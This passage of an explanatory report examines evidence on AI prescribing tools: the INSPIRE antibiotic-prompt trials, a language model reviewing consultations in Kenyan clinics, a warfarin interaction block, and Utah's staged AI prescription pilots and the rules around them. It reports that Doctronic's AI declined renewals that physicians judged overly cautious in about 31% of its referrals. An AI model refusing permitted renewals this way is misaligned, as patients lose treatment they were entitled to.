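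The papers conclude that the prompts reduced the use of broad antibiotics without increasing transfers or length of stay, which is slightly stronger than the data allow. Before the skin trial, Gohil and colleagues set limits for "no worse": the whole confidence interval for the hazard ratio had to be below 1.1 for transfers and above 0.98 for discharge. Neither result in the skin trial met its limit, and for transfers even the central estimate was above 1.1. The paper reports "no evidence of inferiority", which is true but weaker than evidence that the prompts are no worse.

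In the abdominal trial, length of stay met the standard, but Gohil and colleagues call the result for transfers "indeterminate". The two earlier trials set no such limits, though their intervals for transfers also extend beyond 1.1.

The average of the four transfer results, weighted by precision, is a hazard ratio of about 1.07 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.00 to 1.14). This is a rough calculation, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because trials shared hospitals. The result is compatible with no increase and with an increase of 10% or more.

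The pneumonia trial's figures can be used to check whether a real increase in intensive care transfers is likely. After allowing for the change in the other hospitals, the prompts and education spared roughly 2,400 patients a broad antibiotic (about 10.5% of the 22,782 in the test period). If fewer than 2% of them had resistant bacteria, fewer than 50 got a drug that was too narrow. About 1,500 patients in the prompt hospitals went to intensive care, so a 7% increase would mean about 100 extra transfers. Uncovered infections are very unlikely to cause that many, unless cultures missed a lot of resistant bacteria.

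The same calculation shows that the safety outcomes provide little information about individual errors. If 10 of those 50 patients had become seriously ill because of the narrower drug, their cases would not have stood out among 1,500 transfers. A hospital that adopts an AI prescribing tool would have the same difficulty if it tracked only average outcomes, so it would also need to examine the cases in which the recommended drug turned out to be wrong.

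### Patients with cancer

Doctors might reasonably be more reluctant to give narrow antibiotics to patients with weak immune systems. In *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*, Gohil, Avery and colleagues (2026) studied the 36,861 cancer patients in the four trials. The researchers had not built the risk estimates specifically for these patients, and doctors could override the prompt for any reason.

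The reductions in broad-antibiotic days were similar to those for patients in general: 27% for pneumonia, 24% for urinary and abdominal infections and 17% for skin infections. Deaths in hospital, readmissions and transfers to intensive care were similar in the two groups of hospitals.

Among the cancer patients with skin infections, transfers were slightly more common with the prompts (6.7% against 5.3%), as in the full skin trial, but the difference could be due to chance. For the other three infections, transfers were slightly less common with the prompts. These patients were also in the main trials, so the figures are not independent evidence about safety.

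Among patients with severe neutropenia and pneumonia in the prompt hospitals, cultures from 14 of 126 (11%) grew bacteria that required a broad antibiotic, compared with 5% of all the cancer patients with pneumonia. That group average is above the 10% threshold, so a general estimate that put most patients with severe neutropenia below it would be misleading.

The researchers found no clear reduction in broad antibiotics in this subgroup. Gohil and colleagues note that this fits national guidelines, which recommend antibiotics that cover *Pseudomonas* when a neutropenic patient has a fever. Perhaps doctors overrode the prompt for the patients it suited least. If so, they protected these patients by declining it, and they didn't need a specialist's approval to do so. But only 2% to 6% of the cancer patients had severe neutropenia, too few to show whether the prompts were safe for them.

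### A language model in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, a tool based on an OpenAI language model, comments on the whole consultation, whereas INSPIRE's software gave one narrow kind of advice. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) tested AI Consult in 15 outpatient clinics that Penda Health runs in Nairobi, where patients were generally less ill than those on a hospital ward.

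AI Consult ran in the background while the clinician filled in the patient's record, and showed one of three colours. Green meant it had found no problem. Yellow marked a moderate concern, which the clinician could choose to read. Red marked a serious concern, which the clinician had to read before continuing. The clinician made the final decision in every case.

This colour scheme limits interruptions to the concerns that the model rates as most serious. A hospital might want this because, in the simulated prescribing tasks, warnings that interrupted doctors prevented more errors than warnings that did not. However, the scheme depends on the model to identify which problems are serious. If the model misses the danger of an antibiotic for someone on warfarin, the clinician sees green and may assume the order is safe.

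The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who rated a sample of the records found 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the tool. Better notes may explain some of this difference, because the tool commented on what clinicians wrote and the raters judged the written record. OpenAI helped run the study, so it had an interest in the result.

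The effect on patients is less clear. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a real reduction in treatment errors might have little effect on this measure.

AI Consult reviewed plans that clinicians had made, whereas in direct order entry the clinician reviews a plan that the software made. The study is therefore good evidence that a language model can catch some human errors without requiring approval from a second person, but it does not show how well clinicians catch the model's errors.

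### The trial that stopped early

INSPIRE and AI Consult let the clinician proceed. Strom and colleagues tested software that makes proceeding very difficult, using warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the drug pair from the ward example. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia to this near-absolute block or to a control group, and counted how often the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

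| | Near-absolute block | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The block was very effective by this measure. But four patients in the block group had to wait for treatment they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The researchers ended the trial early because of these delays.

If clinicians facing the block had responded like the control group, they would have given up the drug after about 26 of the 194 alerts instead of 111. The block therefore stopped about 85 extra orders, or roughly 21 for each delay the researchers identified. Whether that benefit outweighs the delays depends on how many of the 85 orders would have hurt someone. Many probably would not have, because doctors can often manage the two drugs together. Delays can also cause harm, since a missed dose of warfarin can lead to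 a clot and a late antibiotic can let a serious infection spread.

The trial measured orders rather than bleeding, and four delays are too few to give a reliable rate. Still, it shows that a rule that is generally correct about an interaction can be wrong for a particular patient.

A specialist who had to approve the order could handle such exceptions better than a block, for example by allowing the antibiotic for a patient with no good alternative. But this works only if the specialist answers quickly, because all orders that need approval, even sound ones, are blocked until then.

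### Approval before prescribing and review afterwards

Hospitals have long experience with specialist approval for antibiotics. Under prior approval, a doctor who wants a restricted antibiotic must first get permission from an infectious-disease doctor or a pharmacist. Under review with feedback, the doctor prescribes freely, and a specialist looks at the case later and recommends changes. These two methods correspond closely to the review route and later review, respectively, except that a doctor rather than an AI tool proposes the drug.

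Tamma and colleagues (2017), in *What Is the More Effective Antibiotic Stewardship Intervention*, compared prior approval with later review at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. For four months, two medical teams worked under prior approval and two under later review. The teams then swapped methods for another four months, which helps separate the effect of the method from each team's habits.

Antibiotic use fell in the teams that started with later review, then levelled off when they changed to prior approval. In the teams that started with prior approval, use stayed about the same, then seemed to fall after they changed to later review, though this could be due to chance. The median patient on antibiotics had 8 days of therapy under prior approval and 6 under later review.

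Later review probably did better because the specialist had more information. When a doctor asks for approval on the first evening, the culture results are not back yet. Two or three days later, the specialist can see which bacterium grew and whether the patient is improving, and can recommend a narrower drug or a date to stop. Prior approval mainly affects the first choice of drug, but most of a patient's antibiotic days come after that.

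This counts in favour of later review for decisions that a doctor can safely correct, but not for orders such as penicillin for a patient with a severe allergy, where the first dose can do the harm. Tamma and colleagues also measured mainly how much antibiotic patients received, so a specialist who prevented one dangerous first dose would barely affect the result. The hospital had not assigned teams at random, so other explanations are harder to rule out than in INSPIRE.

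### Waiting for the first dose

Prior approval also takes time. Winters, Thiemann and Brotman (2010), in *Impact of a restrictive antimicrobial policy on the process and timing of antimicrobial administration*, found that first doses were late more often for antibiotics that needed approval than for those that did not. Approval may not be the only cause, because restricted drugs often go to sicker patients with more complicated care, and a ward may not stock them.

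On-screen advice seems to cause little delay by comparison. In the INSPIRE pneumonia trial, the median time to the first antibiotic was 1.5 hours with and without prompts, and in the urinary trial it was 2.5 hours in both groups. Many of those first doses may have involved no prompt, so the medians might not reflect a short delay for patients whose orders did trigger one.

LaRosa and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of Antimicrobial Therapy Orders Circumventing an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program*, studied a hospital where doctors needed approval for restricted antibiotics until 10 pm but could order them freely overnight. Restricted drugs made up a larger share of antibiotic orders in the hour after 10 pm than at other times. Some doctors apparently held back orders until they no longer needed approval, which delays treatment and bypasses the check.

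Requiring approval for AI-drafted orders only during the day could create the same incentive. If orders typed by hand needed no approval, doctors might also type in the suggested drug themselves. Those orders would look like the doctors' own, and the hospital would lose track of how often doctors followed the tool's advice.

These studies concern d, the harm from waiting in the checking model. They show that waits happen and that doctors respond to them, but they do not measure how many patients became sicker as a result. That number will vary widely with the illness. A few hours seldom matter for a mild urinary infection, but a patient with septic shock needs an antibiotic almost at once. A hospital that uses specialist review could allow the first dose of an urgent antibiotic without approval and require approval for the second.

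### Why the trials cannot compare reviewers

None of these studies shows whether a senior doctor or specialist catches more errors than a junior reviewer would. In INSPIRE and AI Consult, the treating clinician decided with or without the software, and the main results combine clinicians with different levels of experience. In the trial by Strom and colleagues, software stopped the order. At Johns Hopkins, antibiotic specialists were involved under both methods, so the study compared early advice with late advice.

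Comparing results across the trials does not solve the problem. The INSPIRE prompts concerned drugs that were usually only broader than necessary, while the Philadelphia block concerned a dangerous combination. The trials also measured different outcomes and gave doctors different amounts of freedom to refuse. Even if a trial of specialist approval reported a larger effect than either of these, the reason could be the specialist's knowledge, the power to block an order or the presence of a second person.

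To isolate the effect of the reviewer's grade, researchers would have to keep everything else the same. Once the treating doctor had signed an AI-drafted order, researchers could randomly assign it to a second doctor of the same grade or to a specialist. Both reviewers would see the same record, have the same time and be equally free to change the order. A third group of orders with no second reviewer would let researchers measure the effect of having any second review.

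Such a trial could be smaller than INSPIRE if it counted errors instead of deaths or transfers. In the worked example, 14 wrong orders per 1,000 get past the misled specialist and 6 get past the better one. If a second junior doctor performed like the misled specialist, a trial would need about 2,400 orders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if a few reviewers handled most of the orders, because the result would then depend heavily on who those reviewers were.

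## Prescribing pilots and the rules on who must confirm

No trial has compared reviewers, but regulators have had to decide who confirms an AI prescription. Utah starts with a doctor approving every prescription and reduces the checking as results come in. Its pilots cover outpatients, and the software replaces the first doctor instead of advising one, so they don't test direct order entry in a hospital. They mainly show how much evidence one regulator wants before it drops a check.

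### Acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah authorized an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. It was one of three new pilots that could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*. Oversight loosens in three stages, as reported by Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

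1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The first stage is a review route and the second is later review. In the third, no doctor looks at most of the prescriptions.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter rules in places. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. Before a company can move on, its AI's decisions must match the physicians' in at least 95% of cases, and the AI must not have missed any "hard stops", the rules that bar it from treating certain patients. In the final stage, physicians review a sample of at least 10% of prescriptions each month. After a severe adverse event, they must again review every prescription.

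The state also chose a condition, acne, for which the harm from a wrong order (H in the checking model) is small. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. Acne is a sensible place to start, but a good record there would be weak evidence that an AI could safely choose antibiotics for people on warfarin.

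### Renewals of existing prescriptions

Utah's earlier pilot, run by the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and renews only prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software compares this with a national prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. It then renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a physician. It may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

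| | Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | Doctronic, renewals (as signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approval before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physician review of every decision afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| After that | Weekly sample | 5% to 10% a month |

The agreement lists 192 drugs and drug combinations. They include apixaban and rivaroxaban, two newer drugs that slow clotting as warfarin does, but not warfarin itself or trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The state later removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

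It also changed the rule for leaving the first phase. Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions in each group of medications, rather than 250 in total, and each group advances separately with the state's approval. This is an improvement because 250 spread over 192 drugs would have averaged little more than one per drug.

Accounts of the second phase conflict. Under the signed agreement, physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes a review of a 10% sample, which would provide far less evidence.

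### Results of the renewal pilot

Doctronic's physicians reviewed the first five months of renewals. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the reviewer wanted more information and a second physician looked at the case. Overall, at least one physician approved 97% of the renewals the AI recommended.

The 97% agreement rate is generous because second physicians apparently saw only the disputed cases, so their reviews could raise the rate but never lower it. If they had also reviewed the other 91%, they would probably have questioned some of those. Nolla's 95% threshold doesn't apply to this pilot, but Doctronic's AI would have failed it at 91% and passed at 97%.

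*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, so a disagreement is not necessarily an error. But the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they would probably miss any drug it had missed.

This is the same problem as the unrecorded warfarin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to the record kept by the patient's usual provider. The slides list better access to records among the pilot's enhancements.

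The AI did not recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions (about 9% of all requests) overly cautious. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would reduce needless referrals but make the earlier results less informative, because the physicians had checked a more cautious version.

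After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic itself rated the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Outside testers found vulnerabilities when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and it has since started an independent evaluation.

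### Supporters and doctors who object

Supporters argue that the alternative to an automated renewal is often no renewal. Doctronic told the state in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions may be more thorough than the check they replace. Matt Pavelle, the other co-founder, attributes 125,000 preventable US deaths a year to people not taking their medication, and about 30% of that problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. The problem is large by those figures, but the pilot has not been shown to reduce it.

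In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that each refill requires a clinical reassessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board learned of the pilot only after it had started. Its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that members were "essentially told" they had no say (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

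The state declined. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The first point is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases, when a physician no longer reviews each renewal. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) similarly complains that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

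Some of the disagreement is about how much evidence is enough. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that AI prescribers should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) supports giving AI more autonomy, but only after prospective studies show outcomes at least comparable to those of established practice. The Utah pilots measure agreement with physicians, which is easier to collect than outcome data. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

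### What 100 cases without an error can show

Suppose physicians find no serious error in Nolla's first 100 patients. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent cases is (1 − p)^100. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

An error rate of 3% is therefore compatible with a perfect record. A tool that made a serious error in 1% of cases would have a 37% chance of completing the first stage without one. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same bound.

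This assumes that the reviewers notice every error. The pharmacists in the Singapore study caught 46% of errors when they worked alone, so the last column shows the bound for reviewers who catch no more than that.

| Cases with no serious error found | Upper bound, perfect reviewers | Upper bound, reviewers who catch 46% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
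| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.52% |

If reviewers caught every error, 100 cases with no errors found would rule out the 4% error rate in the worked example, but 100 is too few if reviewers miss as many errors as the pharmacists did. A second reviewer helps, but if each caught 46% of errors and their misses were unrelated, the upper bound on the error rate after 100 such cases would still be 4.2%.

Whether 3% is acceptable depends on the drug. It may be tolerable for three in 100 patients to get irritated skin, but not for three in 100 to have a serious bleed. To show that an AI tool made dangerous errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 anticoagulant orders, a hospital would need about 3,000 anticoagulant orders without such an error, checked by reviewers who missed nothing. Orders for other drugs, such as laxatives, would not count towards that number.

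The bound also applies only to future cases like those in the sample. If the company updates the model or adds drugs, the count should arguably start again.

Sampling in the last stage can reveal that a tool has become much worse, but it does little to protect individual patients from a rare error. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, five of them seriously wrong, and a physician checks a random 10%. The sample has only about a 41% chance of including any of the five, and an average of 90% of the errors go unreviewed. If a faulty update raised the number of serious errors to 50, the sample would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one.

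A hospital could copy the staged approach by having pharmacists approve the first few hundred AI-drafted orders for each group of drugs. It should set the number of orders according to the harm it wants to rule out and measure how many errors the pharmacists catch.

### US rules on decision support

Under a US law from 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. The FDA explains the limits in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. To escape regulation, software has to meet four conditions:

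- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The last condition matters most for AI-drafted orders. A tool that suggests an antibiotic would have to show the doctor, along with the drug name and dose, what patient data it used, how it reached the suggestion and what important information was missing.

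The FDA has long treated automation bias as a reason for caution. In the 2022 version of the guidance, it warned that people are more likely to over-rely on software that gives one specific answer instead of a list, and it considered such software a device. Under the 2026 revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Urgent decisions remain a problem because the professional may have no time to review the basis for the recommendation.

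Several antibiotics might be reasonable for the woman on warfarin, so a tool that drafted an order for only one would not clearly qualify. A tool that gave a ranked list with reasons would be more likely to qualify. This is slightly odd, since the doctor could sign the first item on the list as quickly as a single drafted order.

The condition also concerns only whether a professional *can* review the basis. That is a weak safeguard, since the medical students and the dermatology doctors often followed wrong advice with a source open in front of them.

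The exemption covers advice to professionals, so it does not clearly apply to a chatbot that deals directly with patients. Some experts told the Associated Press, for *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), that Doctronic had moved into an area the FDA should oversee. The company considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. According to the article, the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

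### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU regulates more of this software. Under its medical device rules, software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an assessment by an outside body, and that makes an AI version "high-risk" under the AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing must be able to:

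- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse it;
- stop the system.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved their start date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The date or the duties could change again, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 14 would not apply to them directly.

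Article 26, which covers organizations that use a system, says a hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. The competence needed presumably depends on the task. A first-year doctor may be competent to confirm paracetamol but not a new drug for a patient on warfarin. A junior doctor also cannot oversee the tool without the authority to reject a draft.

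Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since flawed advice lowered scores even among the AI-trained doctors in Qazi's first trial.

The FDA guidance refers to health professionals in general, and the AI Act to competent people. Neither requires a particular grade of doctor, or a second person to approve a drug order. Article 14 of the Act does require at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, but only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. The lawmakers evidently considered double confirmation and did not extend it to medicine, so each hospital has to decide whether to require it.

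### The American Medical Association

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, adopted a policy in 2026 that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. It supports AI as a tool for doctors and has called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI in medicine. When Utah announced its prescription renewal pilot, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, warned about AI prescribing without physician input, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*.

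This position rules out the last stage of the Utah pilots more clearly than it rules out direct order entry, in which a physician still signs. A first-year resident is a physician, so a licensing rule does not determine whether they need a specialist's approval. The AMA has an interest in the outcome because its members would lose work to an AI that could prescribe alone. That does not make its safety concerns wrong.

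### Who is liable

Courts have had few chances to rule on AI-drafted orders, so most analysis rests on older cases about people. In general, a doctor who signs an order must take reasonable care, and "the computer suggested it" is not a defence by itself.

The English case *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* resembles the review route. A junior doctor caring for a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery and asked a senior to check. The senior missed the mistake and later repeated it. The Court of Appeal held that inexperience does not lower the standard of care, but that the junior had met the standard by asking for help. It found the senior negligent and the health authority liable as the employer. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the error had caused the baby's blindness.

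By that reasoning, responsibility for an AI-drafted order would fall roughly as follows:

| | Direct route | Review route |
|---|---|---|
| Signing junior | Responsible for a careless signature, and for not asking when help was needed | Better protected after drawing the problem to the senior's attention |
| Senior or specialist | Possibly responsible for poor supervision | Responsible for a careless approval, and possibly for a careless rejection |
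| Hospital | Usually liable for its employees' negligence, and possibly for an unsafe system | The same, including for harmful delays in approval |

Details differ between countries and US states, and the hospital's position may be more complicated if the doctor is not an employee. Still, the case shows that mandatory review can move legal responsibility to the senior reviewer without preventing the error.

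It could also make the junior less careful, if they believe the specialist's approval removes the risk of blame. They would be wrong if they knew something the specialist cannot see, such as a drug the patient mentioned at the bedside.

Utah's agreements divide responsibility differently. Every prescription goes out under a physician's name and licence, and the company must carry malpractice insurance for the AI or insure itself. Doctronic has a policy that explicitly covers its AI, according to Medical Economics (2026). Patients can still sue, but the state agreed not to discipline a Doctronic physician who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is hard to reconcile with the state's published assurance that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched".

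### A signature without time to check

One objection to all these arrangements is that the person who signs can be blamed for a prescription without having had time to check it. The last phase of the renewal pilot is an extreme case, because if physicians sample 5% to 10% of renewals, at least 90% will carry the name of a physician who may never have read them. Even in the first phase, when physicians approved every renewal, Pavelle described the arrangement as "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work".

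On a hospital ward, the problem is usually a shortage of time. The Mayo Clinic pharmacists spent a median of 10 seconds on each order. At that speed, reviewing 1,000 orders takes under three hours. If they spent two minutes on each order to open the chart, check the other drugs and find the latest INR, it would take 33 hours. If a hospital staffs the review for three hours but blames the reviewer for errors that only the 33-hour version would find, the review does more to protect the hospital legally than to make patients safer.

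The same applies to a junior doctor under direct order entry. If a tool drafts orders faster than the doctor can check them, the doctor becomes responsible for more decisions per hour and may lose time they would have spent thinking about the patient.

Removing the doctor's signature would lose two benefits. People check more carefully when they expect to answer for their own performance, as the experiments on shared monitoring found, and a named doctor gives patients and pharmacists someone to call. But responsibility can only improve checking if the signer has enough time and information to judge the recommendation and is free to refuse it.

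A 2019 AMA policy partly answers the objection. Under the policy, an organization that mandates the use of an AI system in a way that prevents doctors from reducing the risk should bear the liability. The AI Act's requirement for "necessary support" could be read to include enough time, though no court has settled that. A hospital could apply the same principle voluntarily by recording how long signers spend on AI drafts and how often they change them, and by capping drafts per shift if the times are too short for anyone to have opened the chart.
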